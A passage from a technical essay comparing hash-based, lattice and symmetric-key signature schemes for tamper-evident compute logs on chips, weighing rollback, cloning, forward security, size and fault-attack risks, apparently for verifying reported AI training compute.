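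The backup feature is also a problem for a log, because anyone who has the seed can set up another device that signs under the same public key. This is useful for a wallet owner, but for a log it means the signer can be cloned. A follow-up, *SHRIMPS* (jonasnick, 2026), lets many devices share a seed, each producing signatures of about 2,564 bytes.

### Symmetric keys that change with every entry

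A log can avoid public-key signatures altogether if the chip and the verifier share a secret key. For each entry, the chip computes a short tag from the key and the chain digest, then replaces the key with its hash:

tagᵢ = HMAC(Kᵢ, hᵢ), then Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ).

HMAC is a standard way to turn a hash function into a keyed one, and Valsorda recommends it with SHA-256 for authentication between parties who share a key. The chip erases Kᵢ after use, so a thief cannot recover the keys for earlier entries. Each tag is 32 bytes long and needs only a few hash calls to compute. At one tag a minute, ten years of tags take up 168 MB.

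But the verifier needs the first key to check the tags, and anyone with that key can compute every later key and forge the whole log. If a regulator accuses a company of unreported training, a court cannot tell whether the chip or the regulator made the tags. Under a treaty, neither side would have reason to trust a log the other could have written. NIST describes convincing a third party as a basic purpose of digital signatures, and tags made with shared keys cannot do this.

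Tags can still help between signatures. A chip that signs every hour could send a tagged digest every minute, so that a holder who controls the network could not replace the digest unnoticed. The next signature would then give the verifier evidence to show others.

### How the options compare

A rolled-back chip can produce a second history with any of these schemes, so the table shows only what else the rollback damages.

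| Scheme | Damage to the key from rollback | Forward security | Bytes per signature | Signatures per key | Security depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS, height 25, base 256 | Outsiders may forge entries at reused leaves | No, unless the chip uses separate trees and erases their seeds | 1,932 | 33.5 million | Hash functions |
| SLH-DSA-128s | None | With a new key for each period | 7,856 | 2⁶⁴ | Hash functions |
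| SLH-DSA, smallest draft set | Almost none | With a new key for each period | 3,856 | 16.8 million | Hash functions |
| ML-DSA-44 | None | With a new key for each period | 2,420 | No practical limit | Lattice problems and hash functions |
| SLH-DSA root above LMS trees | None after a restart; reused leaves if someone copies a running signer | Only if the chip erases the root key | 9,364, or about 1,460 in an archive | No practical limit | Hash functions |
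| SHRINCS | Outsiders may forge with reused leaves if the chip misses the loss | No, because the seed stays the same | 324 at first, up to about 7,900 | No practical limit for a log | Hash functions |
| Evolving symmetric key | None | Yes, except against the verifier | 32 | No practical limit | Hash functions and an honest verifier |

#### The case against LMS and XMSS

Wiggers and colleagues advise most applications to use stateless schemes, unless these are too slow or too large and the operator tightly controls the signing environment. Both conditions are hard for a compute log to meet. With SLH-DSA-128s, the hourly logs of 100,000 chips would take up 69 TB, which fits on four large hard drives, and ML-DSA could sign every minute using about as much storage as LMS. Tight control is difficult because the signing environment belongs to the party under audit.

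Ericsson likewise wants NIST to recommend stateless signatures in general, because the rules on state and key export give users too many ways to make a damaging mistake. If a firmware bug makes an ML-DSA signer repeat a serial number after a power failure, the log contains two genuine entries with the same number. With LMS, the same bug may let an outsider forge a third entry, and even an honest holder may be unable to prove which entries are real.

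#### The reply

A logging chip needs a protected counter to guard against rollback, whichever signature scheme it uses. The same counter can supply the leaf index for LMS, so LMS adds little hardware. If the counter isn't trustworthy enough for LMS, the log isn't reliably protected against rollback under any scheme.

This reply answers the objection about cost but not the one about counter failure, because the holder can try to blame a forger after such a failure only when using LMS. The difference is small if the verifier receives every signature promptly and penalises any reuse, but larger if an inspector sees the log only once a year.

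The case for LMS is stronger when an attacker can tamper with the hardware. SLH-DSA still contains one-time keys, which sign the same tree roots repeatedly. A hardware fault can make one of these keys sign a different value, and *SLasH-DSA* (Boy, Purnal and colleagues, 2025) showed that such faults can lead to forged signatures. A single LMS tree never signs a root, so it avoids this attack, although faults could still corrupt its counter.

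LMS also needs far less computation than SLH-DSA. The small processor could make an LMS signature in 46 milliseconds, so it could sign every minute without relying on lattices. If hourly signatures are enough, the processor could use SLH-DSA instead, and LMS would lose most of this advantage.
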